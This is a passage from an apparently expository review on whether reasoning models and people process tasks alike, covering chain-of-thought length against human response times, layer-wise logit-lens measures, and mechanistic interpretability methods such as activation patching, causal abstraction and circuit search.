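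DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought for problems that took people longer. Within a task, the average correlation between human time and token count was 0.57, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives the range across tasks as 0.34 to 0.89. The correlation between the averages for the seven tasks was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while the grid puzzles took the most of both. Five other reasoning models gave similar results.

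The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it is based on seven points, and any system for which small sums are easier than grid puzzles will produce part of it. The correlations within tasks are more informative, since they compare problems of the same type, but a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in human times.

The match suggests that features that make a problem harder for people also tend to make it harder for the model. It doesn't show that people and the model take the same steps. Suppose one system adds 47 + 38 + 26 column by column, while another adds the tens first and then the units. Both will take longer than they would for 47 + 38 because they have more to do. Sternberg's argument depended on two searches that would produce different slopes, but almost every procedure for addition takes more work with a third number. Marin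 Dujmović made a similar objection in 2026, comparing people and models to birds and cars. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match was worth explaining but that they were not claiming a shared algorithm.

Another critic, Yueqing Hu, argued that the text in a chain of thought may help the model reach an answer without describing how it does so. De Varda himself told MIT News that the chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. The length of a chain still measures extra computation, because each token means another forward pass even if the words misdescribe it. But the text is much weaker evidence of the model's intermediate states, because it may not describe them. Newell and Simon could use a person's remarks to reconstruct the path through a puzzle only because they took those remarks to report real states.

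### Does more effort change the match?

Ivan Vankov and colleagues tested whether token counts measure effort by changing the reasoning effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Switching between low, medium and high effort made almost no difference to accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that the model wrote long chains of thought for questions as simple as 2 + 2, and suspected that it had learned to be wordy.

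Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the manipulation with that model and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the grid puzzles. The correlation with human times across tasks was nearly the same at low (0.893), medium (0.887) and high effort (0.892). Hu and Wang concluded that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens, and that the effort setting only limits how many it can use.

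However, the setting barely changed the number of tokens. In arithmetic, the average chain was about as long at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang had written that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative in this case, which seems right. If people in an experiment ignored an instruction to hurry, the results would not show that hurrying has no effect on them.

Their arithmetic results are more useful because they controlled the difficulty of the problems, as a complexity profile requires. They compared subtraction with addition, sums that need a carry with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers, each in digits and in words. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The 48 include each contrast at three effort settings that produced nearly the same chains, so there are closer to 16 independent results. People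 were reliably slower when a sum in digits needed a carry, but not when the sum was in words. The larger model also used reliably more tokens when a sum in digits needed a carry, but the smaller one did not.

The carry effect is hard to explain by wordiness alone. It suggests that something about carrying requires extra computation from the larger model, at least when it writes its working in digits. But many procedures have to handle carries, so the direction of the effect doesn't show which one the model uses. A sharper test would compare predictions about the size of the effect, such as whether the number of tokens rises by a fixed amount for each carry or with the value of the smaller number.

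Training seems to affect how closely models match human times. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment on models trained to imitate the chains of stronger reasoning models. These models still wrote long chains, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

### Controlling for the length of the question

A simpler explanation of the correlations is that long questions take people longer to read and give models more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested this with 120 people and 160 short stories. Each item gave the beginning and end of a story and asked which of two explanations fitted better. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". His phone ringing during a performance explains this better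 than his jumping up in front of everyone.

Reading time was a confound, since item length correlated at 0.67 with how long people took. Arthur therefore removed the part of both the human times and the token counts that length could predict, and correlated what was left. All seven reasoning models still showed a positive correlation, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. People's times are noisy, so no model could have predicted them perfectly. Arthur estimated that the best model accounted for 35% of the explainable variation.

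Single runs are noisy too. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B on each item 25 times, with some randomness in its token choices, and averaged the lengths, which raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Models and people also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong.

Arthur chose this task because the story items have no obvious marker of difficulty. A syllogism's form can indicate how hard it is, so a model might learn to write more for certain forms without searching any harder. The results make it unlikely that question length explains the whole match. They are weaker evidence that reasoning models are special, because DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that Arthur prompted to think step by step, also showed a correlation of 0.20, and the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 was not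 statistically reliable.

### Right and wrong answers

Two systems can have difficulty with the same problems and still respond to that difficulty differently. Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues' study with this in mind. For the grid puzzles, the token counts of five reasoning models correlated modestly with human times, between 0.16 and 0.30. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same item, so that its difficulty could not explain any difference between them. The table converts Wang's estimates into percentages.

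| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model attempts, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The grid puzzles give the firmest result, based on 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles. The human figure for intuitive reasoning could be due to chance. For relational reasoning, each model made only five to eight errors, and the models' figure changed sign when Wang analysed people and models together.

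Part of the explanation is that some people give up. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts at the grid puzzles, people made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed chains kept going instead, and contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful chains of the same length.

Other studies have also linked wrong answers to long reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors in questions about what other people believe clustered among extremely long responses, especially in the hardest of three question sets. It excluded OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI does not disclose their full reasoning. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found that wrong answers had longer chains of reasoning in reasoning tasks, but found no clear relation in tasks that mainly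 require seeing what is in a picture. Neither result comes from comparing attempts at the same question, so both could arise because hard questions produce long chains and many errors.

Wang's comparison avoids that problem, but it can't show how long a particular person or model would persist on a second try. Each model tried each item once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, and the human data don't identify who made each attempt. Wang proposes giving the same model different token budgets at random and measuring how often it succeeds, which would show whether the extra tokens help.

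If the result holds up, it is evidence that people and these models use different rules for stopping. Such a mismatch is more informative about algorithms than the correlations are, because it counts against the specific claim that both systems search in the same way and stop under the same conditions. They could still take similar steps until one of them stops.

### Counting layers

Even when a model answers in a single forward pass, it can reach its answer at an earlier layer for some questions than for others. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) measured this in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* using the logit lens. This method converts the running vector after a middle layer into token probabilities, as the model normally does only after the last layer. The result shows which answer the model would favour if the pass ended there.

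Many of their questions had a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much larger. For each layer ℓ they computed

*D*(ℓ) = log *p*(correct answer) − log *p*(tempting answer)

which is positive when the layer favours the correct answer. The "time to decision" is the layer from which *D* stays at zero or above until the end, or the last layer if the model ends up favouring the wrong answer. The "change of mind" measures how far the model moved away from the wrong answer. If *m* is the lowest value of *D* in any layer, then the change of mind is 0 when *m* is not negative, and otherwise

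min(0, *D*(last layer)) − *m*

Suppose *D* takes the values −0.5, −2, −1, 0.5 and 3 across a network's five layers. The time to decision is 4 and the change of mind is 0 − (−2) = 2. If the last value were −1, the model would end up favouring Chicago, with a time to decision of 5 and a change of mind of only 1.

The study covered 18 language models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and two vision transformers. The six tasks were recalling capitals, choosing between two possible capitals, classifying animals (a whale is a mammal but looks like a fish), working out someone's gender when it conflicts with a stereotype about their job, judging syllogisms, and recognising objects in distorted pictures. The first five used text questions with a competing answer. On these, models generally settled on an answer later when the wrong one was tempting. They also switched between answers more,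 except in the gender and syllogism tasks.

The pattern varied with model size. When recalling capitals, the medium-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting but wrong city in its middle layers and the correct one in later layers. The much smaller GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while the largest model, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the correct one throughout.

Hu, Lepori and Franke then asked whether such measures could predict people's behaviour, including response times, typing corrections and the curves of mouse movements. They had human data for every domain except gender. As a baseline they used measures from the last layer, such as the probability of the correct answer. Adding a measure of what happened across the layers often improved the predictions, for pictures as well as text, though many combinations explained almost nothing. Larger models predicted people's behaviour better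 in the syllogism domain but worse in the animal domain.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like*, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in reading. Earlier layers corresponded better to how long people's eyes rested on a word, and later layers corresponded better to slower signals such as the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

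These studies derive a graded measure of difficulty from a forward pass with a fixed number of layers. However, a layer is not a step in a known algorithm, and the time to decision only marks when an answer becomes readable through the lens. The lens can also give inaccurate readings for layers that store information in a different form, although a version trained to correct for this gave similar results where it was available.

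At least two algorithms could explain the Illinois example. A network might retrieve Chicago as a candidate, check it and replace it with Springfield. Or it might gather evidence for both cities from the start, with the evidence for Chicago arriving in earlier layers because the name is more common. In both cases, Chicago would be the leading answer at first, and Springfield would replace it only in late layers. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to alter the trace of Chicago in the middle layers and see whether the network still arrived at Springfield in the same way.

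## How is an algorithm recovered from a network, and is the answer unique?

To recover an algorithm from a network, researchers must find out what the algorithm's steps are and where in the network they happen. They can start with either one.

Some researchers first find the circuit behind a behaviour and then work out what each part contributes. Others start with an algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and look for internal states that behave like its intermediate results. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that the second approach can't find an algorithm that nobody has proposed. Starting with the circuit leaves more room to find an unexpected algorithm, but different ways of analysing the network can yield different circuits for the same behaviour.

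*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Observation alone can mislead. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity from a layer. If the layer holds *a* and *b* separately, the probe may produce *a* + *b* by doing the addition itself, even if the network never computes that sum. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and watch the output.

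### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, researchers replace the output of one part of a network with zero or with its average, and measure how much performance on a task drops. If ablating one attention head cut a model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 20%, the result wouldn't show whether the head matters for addition itself or for something addition depends on, such as reading digits.

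The choice of replacement value also affects the result. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) describes the common criticism that zero is arbitrary. Suppose a part's output always lies between 90 and 110, and later layers rely on it being near 100. Setting it to zero would disrupt those layers even if the variation between 90 and 110 had nothing to do with the task. Using the average avoids this problem, but if two parts do the same job, removing one may still change nothing. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a part of a language model that contributed little can take over when researchers remove another, which McGrath and colleagues called the hydra effect in 2023.

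Activation patching replaces a value inside a network with one from another run of the same network. Researchers might run a model on "The capital of Texas is", save the state at one layer and position, and put it into a run on "The capital of Illinois is". If the answer changes from Springfield to Austin, that state carries the information that made the answers differ. It might represent Texas, Austin or something in between, and the swap alone doesn't show which. The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Both of these ask for a capital, so swapping states between them can't reveal which parts of the network detect the kind of question being asked.

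Testing every connection by hand is impractical because even the smallest version of GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections, as usually counted, between its heads, feed-forward parts, input and output. Chen and colleagues describe several ways to automate the search. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time and restoring it if the output changes too much. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all the connections at once from how sensitive the output is to small changes in each. Edge pruning learns an on-off switch for every connection, favoring circuits that are small and accurate. Each method returns a list of connections, and researchers still have to work out what those connections compute.

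### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Single neurons are awkward units for that work, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide better units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns from a large collection of recorded activations to rebuild each one from a few entries in a big dictionary. If *x* is a recorded vector, the autoencoder approximates it as

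*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*) · *d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*) · *d*₂ + …

The vector *b* and the directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on stay the same for every text. The strengths *f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*) and so on vary, and training pushes most of them to zero. Researchers label each direction by looking at the texts for which its strength is highest, such as texts about Texas.

The resulting list of candidate features leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and it doesn't show how one feature affects another. It also depends on the researchers' choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses "feature splitting", in which different settings yield coarser or finer features, with no principled way to choose between them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists features that never activate, duplicate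 features, and dictionaries that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, add the connections between features. They rely on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward part's output from its input. Researchers replace the feed-forward parts with transcoders, run the model on one prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one. They then drop the weak contributions, which leaves a graph that runs from the words of the prompt, through features, to the candidate answers.

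An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so researchers need many graphs to support a claim about how a model adds or plans in general. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so a graph can show that a head brought "Texas" to the final position but not why the head attended to that word. The graph describes a substitute for the model, with error terms for whatever the transcoders get wrong. Researchers therefore test it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

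### Causal abstraction

Researchers can test whether a network uses a particular algorithm by predicting what swapping a state between runs should do, then making the swap. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*, with *a* + *b* held in a particular state. Researchers run the network on (2, 3, 4) and save that state. Then they run it on (1, 1, 5), where the answer would normally be 7, and replace the same state with the saved one. If the hypothesis is right, the saved state holds 2 + 3 = 5, the network adds *c* = 5 from the second run, and the output is 10. If the state holds *b* + *c* instead, its saved value is 3 + 4 = 7, the network adds *a* = 1 from the second run, and the output is 8.

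A swap of this kind is called an interchange intervention. The table gives the predictions for several hypotheses about what the state holds.

| What the state holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| *a* + *c* | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| *a* alone | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 |
| *b* alone | 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 |
| *c* alone | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| Nothing relevant | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |

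One swap is not enough, because an output of 8 fits both *b* + *c* and *a* alone. Putting the same saved state into a run on (1, 1, 1) would distinguish them: the output would be 8 if the state stores *b* + *c* and 4 if it stores *a* alone. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

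Even perfect accuracy would not show that the network has already added *a* and *b*. A state that holds 2 and 3 separately would also give 10, because the swap would carry over both numbers and the network could add all three later. To find out, researchers would also have to examine the state itself, for instance by checking whether 2 and 3 produce the same state as 1 and 4. The difference matters when comparing the network with people, because someone who has worked out 2 + 3 has a 5 in mind, while someone who is still remembering both numbers does not.

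Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general definition. They treat both the network *L* and the algorithm *H* as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. A function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if, for every intervention *i* that the translation covers,

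τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

The equation means that researchers get the same result whether they intervene on the network and translate what happens, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the equation alone does not specify where in the network each variable of the algorithm is. A constructive abstraction adds this by assigning each variable its own group of network parts, with no overlap between groups. It can ignore differences within a group, which is why a network that carries 2 and 3 separately still counts as implementing (*a* + *b*) + *c*.

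Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate neurons. Suppose *S* stands for *a* + *b*, and two neurons hold

*n*₁ = *S* + 2*c* and *n*₂ = 2*S* − *c*

The next layer outputs (3*n*₁ + *n*₂)/5, which equals *S* + *c*, so the network adds correctly. On (2, 3, 4) the neurons are 13 and 6, and on (1, 1, 5) they are 12 and −1. Putting the first neuron's value from the first run into the second run gives 7.6, doing this with the second neuron gives 8.4, and doing it with both gives 9. None of these is 10, the correct output for *S* = 5 from the first run and *c* = 5 from the second. The network encodes *S*, the sum *a* + *b*, in a direction that runs across both neurons, because (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂)/5 always equals *S*. Similarly, (2*n*₁ − *n*₂)/5 always equals *c*. If researchers change *S* from 2 to 5 in the second run and leave *c* alone, the neurons become 15 and 5, and the output is 10.

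Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. Researchers supply a network, an algorithm and many pairs of inputs, and the method adjusts the change of axes until swaps along the new axes produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe its use on a small network trained on a task from animal psychology. The network received two pairs of objects and had to classify the pairs as alike if both contained matching objects or neither did. The proposed algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. After a simple rotation of the axes, the method found directions that fitted this algorithm, although no grouping of neurons did.

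### Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it fits the network, but they don't always mean the same kind of fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which their intermediate states also match at each layer. This is close to the distinction between weak and strong equivalence. A program that computes *a* + (*b* + *c*) is behaviourally faithful to a network that computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*, but not explanatorily faithful.

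Tests of circuits are mostly behavioural. Researchers ask whether a circuit does the task without the rest of the network, whether the rest fails without the circuit (completeness), and whether the circuit has any unnecessary parts (minimality). These conditions don't pick out a single circuit. Suppose a behaviour survives as long as either part A remains or parts B and C both remain. Then A is a minimal circuit, and so are B and C together, because neither B nor C is enough without the other. A search that removes A first will end with B and C and miss the smaller circuit. The post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that the usual formal versions of these conditions are weaker still, because a circuit can pass all three tests and contain a smaller circuit that also passes them.

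### Many circuits for one behaviour

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for competing circuits. Their main task was to continue sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name that occurs only once. A circuit had to do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

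The researchers found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each favoured the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. With either circuit removed, the rest of the network scored about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other language tasks, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

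They also ran the search 20 times, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. They concluded that a task has no single mechanism in the network, but the results seem to fit a small common core with a large and variable remainder. The first pair of circuits shared 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected from random sets of the same size, even though the search penalised overlap. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. The 11 shared connections also did the task with over 90% accuracy by themselves.

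Chen and colleagues do not think the core is essential either. They reduced it to three connections, which lead from the input to the first feed-forward part, from there to one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. This circuit was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, well below chance. When the researchers searched for circuits that used none of the three, they found none with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they did find good ones when they split the sentences by the order of the names.

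That last result is weaker than it looks, because splitting the task may have replaced it with an easier one. If all the sentences follow the order of the mango example, the right answer is always the first name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing that name without checking which one occurs twice.

The three-connection circuit also shows how little behavioural faithfulness can establish. Its attention head receives the content of the words but no information about where to attend, so it should weight every word equally. Its output can then depend on which words appear and how often, but not on who gave what to whom. That may be enough to distinguish a name that occurs twice from one that occurs once, but it doesn't show that the full model, with its other connections, solves the task by counting names.

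The circuits differ partly because the criteria for accepting them are loose. When Chen and colleagues used edge pruning and required a circuit only to do the task, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they required it to reproduce the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. They suggest that the stricter target preserves connections unrelated to the task. It may also exclude shortcuts that get the name right in a different way from the full model.

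Some of the variation in recovered circuits comes from the search methods. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, but changing the order in which ACDC processed them changed the circuits it found. Only 174 of 608 connections appeared in every circuit. Changing only the names in the sentences also changed the circuits that edge attribution patching found. These results show that the methods are unstable, but not necessarily that the network contains many mechanisms.

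Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that a model's output is the sum of many small contributions, so very different subsets can have nearly the same total. Suppose 100 parts each add one point in favour of Juana, and she needs 20 points to win. Any 20 parts will then do the task, and there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose them. The full network uses all 100. Here there are many circuits but only one algorithm, adding up the points, so disagreement about circuits doesn't always mean disagreement about the algorithm.

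### Why the best circuit is hard to find

A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, so nobody can find its smallest circuit by checking them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for many kinds of circuit, no method can find the smallest one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt this, but nobody has proved it false.

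One problem is to find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. This is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is in a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Researchers can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once. To check it on all inputs, they have to search for an input on which it fails, which can take a very long time.

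It is also hard in general to find small sets of neurons to ablate or patch, or to guarantee a circuit only slightly larger than the smallest. A direct test of uniqueness would require counting the circuits of a given size, which is hard too. Under a further unproved assumption, the difficulty remains even in shallow networks.

These results are about the worst case, and the proofs are for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple design that transformers use in their feed-forward parts. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. They also show that it is easy to meet a less demanding goal, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit does the task and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, though it may contain others that it doesn't need. The whole network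 does the task and an empty one does not, so if researchers remove the neurons one by one, some removal must be the first to break the behaviour. The neurons left just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues think fast methods such as ACDC produce roughly this. That would explain why the circuits these methods find work on the test examples but contain surplus parts and can fail on other inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead pursues automated searches with provable guarantees.

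### Many algorithms for one network

Different descriptions can fit a network even when people agree on which parts are involved. For example, a small network might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One hidden neuron is 1 if at least one input is 1, another is 1 if both are, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. On one description, the network makes these two checks and subtracts. On another, the two neurons together hold a count of the inputs that are 1, with (0, 0) for none, (1, 0) for one and (1, 1) for two, and the network then tests whether the count is one. Both descriptions predict the result of swapping both neurons' values together for their values on another input.

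In 2025 Méloux and colleagues asked whether a network's behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation. Using small networks and simple tasks, they found that many circuits and many algorithms can fit the same network. Chen and colleagues consider this the closest predecessor of their work, but note that it did not test language models.

An alignment map is the change of axes that researchers apply to a layer before a swap and undo afterwards. In the example with *n*₁ and *n*₂, the map was linear, because each new coordinate was a weighted sum of the neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions a network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that solves it.

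The conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can; that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart; and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. The network must also solve the task and have enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The map can achieve this by computing the algorithm's intermediate values itself. Suppose a network adds *a*, *b* and *c* by an unknown method, and the state of one layer still identifies the input as (2, 3, 4). A complicated enough map can recover the input from that state, compute *b* + *c* = 7, and make 7 one of its coordinates. When this 7 is swapped into the run on (1, 1, 5), the reverse map can produce a state from which the later layers output 8. A different map can do the same for *a* + *b*, making the output 10. Both hypotheses then pass the swap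 test in the same network, so the test no longer distinguishes them.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find such maps by accident. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The algorithm they tested first checks which of two patterns the names follow, then picks the first or second name accordingly. Only the two largest models had learned the task. But when the weights were random, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size. A model with random weights has no procedure for retrieving names, so the map must have supplied one.

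A natural response is to allow only linear maps. With linear maps, the largest Pythia model came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes that networks store their variables along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that violates this assumption, but they cite a counterexample in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's place in the sequence.

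Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike its training inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, accuracy was low. This is good evidence that the maps had learned facts about particular names instead of the model's procedure. The same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test is demanding only if the new inputs differ enough from the training inputs.

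### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers faced a similar problem before neural networks were common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple accounts of implementation make it trivial. If a system implements a program whenever its states can be paired with the program's states, then even a rock implements every program, because its temperature at each successive moment can be paired with the program's next state. Many philosophers replied that the pairing must also hold for what the system would have done under other conditions. David Chalmers added that a program's state has several components, and that each must correspond to its own part of the system.

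Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as a precise version of this reply. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if some permitted translation of the system's variables makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the system. They recognise that Sutter's theorem is a stronger version of the old objection, because its mappings do satisfy causal conditions. If any translation is allowed, almost every network implements every algorithm for the task it solves.

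They keep the account and accept that implementation in this minimal sense is easy to achieve. Someone who knows the translation can intervene on the network and predict the outcome from the algorithm, which is what many philosophers ask of a causal explanation. But they argue that the translation may not provide a good explanation.

Their example is a second circuit for comparing two pairs of objects. The ordinary circuit computes a result for each pair and compares the two results. The second circuit computes the first pair's result, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and copies that answer to the output. No component computes the second pair's result, but it can be deduced from the first pair's result and the final answer, so a reversible translation turns this circuit into the ordinary one. However, researchers can change the first pair's result without changing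 the second's by setting one variable in the ordinary circuit, whereas in the second circuit they have to rewire the component that holds the final answer.

Geiger and colleagues think people are reluctant to call these the same algorithm because they expect an explanation to cover new cases. If a child judges each pair separately, someone who teaches her to tell up arrows from down arrows can expect her to manage pairs of arrows too. Researchers who read an algorithm into a system through a contrived translation have no reason to expect it to cover new cases in this way. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment on language models by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

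Simplicity also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network that adds three numbers nearly always passes on *a* + *b* correctly, but passes on 6 for 2 + 3. The algorithm that fits the network perfectly contains a special rule for 2 and 3, so under that algorithm the 6 is not a mistake. To call it one, researchers have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues make this point about representation in general, but it applies directly to comparisons between networks and people, which often rely on the mistakes each makes.

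Their defence works better for implementation than for strong equivalence. If any reversible translation were allowed, a network that meets the theorem's conditions could be described both as adding column by column and as adding by counting on. We would then learn nothing new about the network or a person from finding that the person also adds by counting on. Comparing the two therefore requires the extra demands that Geiger and colleagues place on explanation. Explanatory faithfulness requires them too, because checking whether the intermediate states match also involves a translation between the two.

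### Accepting several descriptions

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and a whole process in another. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a description of a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, feature splitting may just show that a network can be described at different levels of detail.

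*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar position from the practical problem of comparing networks. It argues that comparing interpretations at all requires accepting that one circuit may have different interpretations at different levels of detail. It also argues that researchers must restrict which alignments they permit, because otherwise circuits with surplus parts would all count as equivalent.

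This pluralism makes sense for the network that outputs 1 when its input contains exactly one 1, because the count is only a coarser description of the two checks. But it doesn't apply to every disagreement. If one researcher thinks a state holds *a* + *b* and another thinks it holds *b* + *c*, they predict different outputs, 10 and 8, for the same swap. If both use the same kind of map and choose it before they see the result, at least one of them is wrong.

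## When do two networks count as running the same algorithm?

Two networks can go through steps that match in outline but differ in detail. Whether they run the same algorithm then depends on how much detail the comparison includes. Small networks trained on modular addition show this problem most clearly, because researchers have worked out their procedures more completely than those of almost any other network. Addition modulo *p* is addition on a clock with *p* hours, numbered from 0 to *p* − 1. On a seven-hour clock, moving four hours on from 5 leads to 2, so 5 + 4 = 2.

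### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It eventually got nearly all of the remaining sums right.

The algorithm they found, which later researchers named the clock, treats each number as an angle. A number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers go round the circle once, in order. With *k* = 2 each step is twice as long, so they go round twice. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and adds two angles by the usual trigonometric rules:

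cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) · cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) · sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) · cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) · sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) · cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) · sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of full turns. If *p* is prime, that happens only for the right answer.

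For *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, each hour is 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7, which add to 462.9. That is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. So 2 gets a score of 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 still get 0.62. The network can widen this gap by adding the scores from several frequencies, as the table shows for 5 + 4.

| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
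|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

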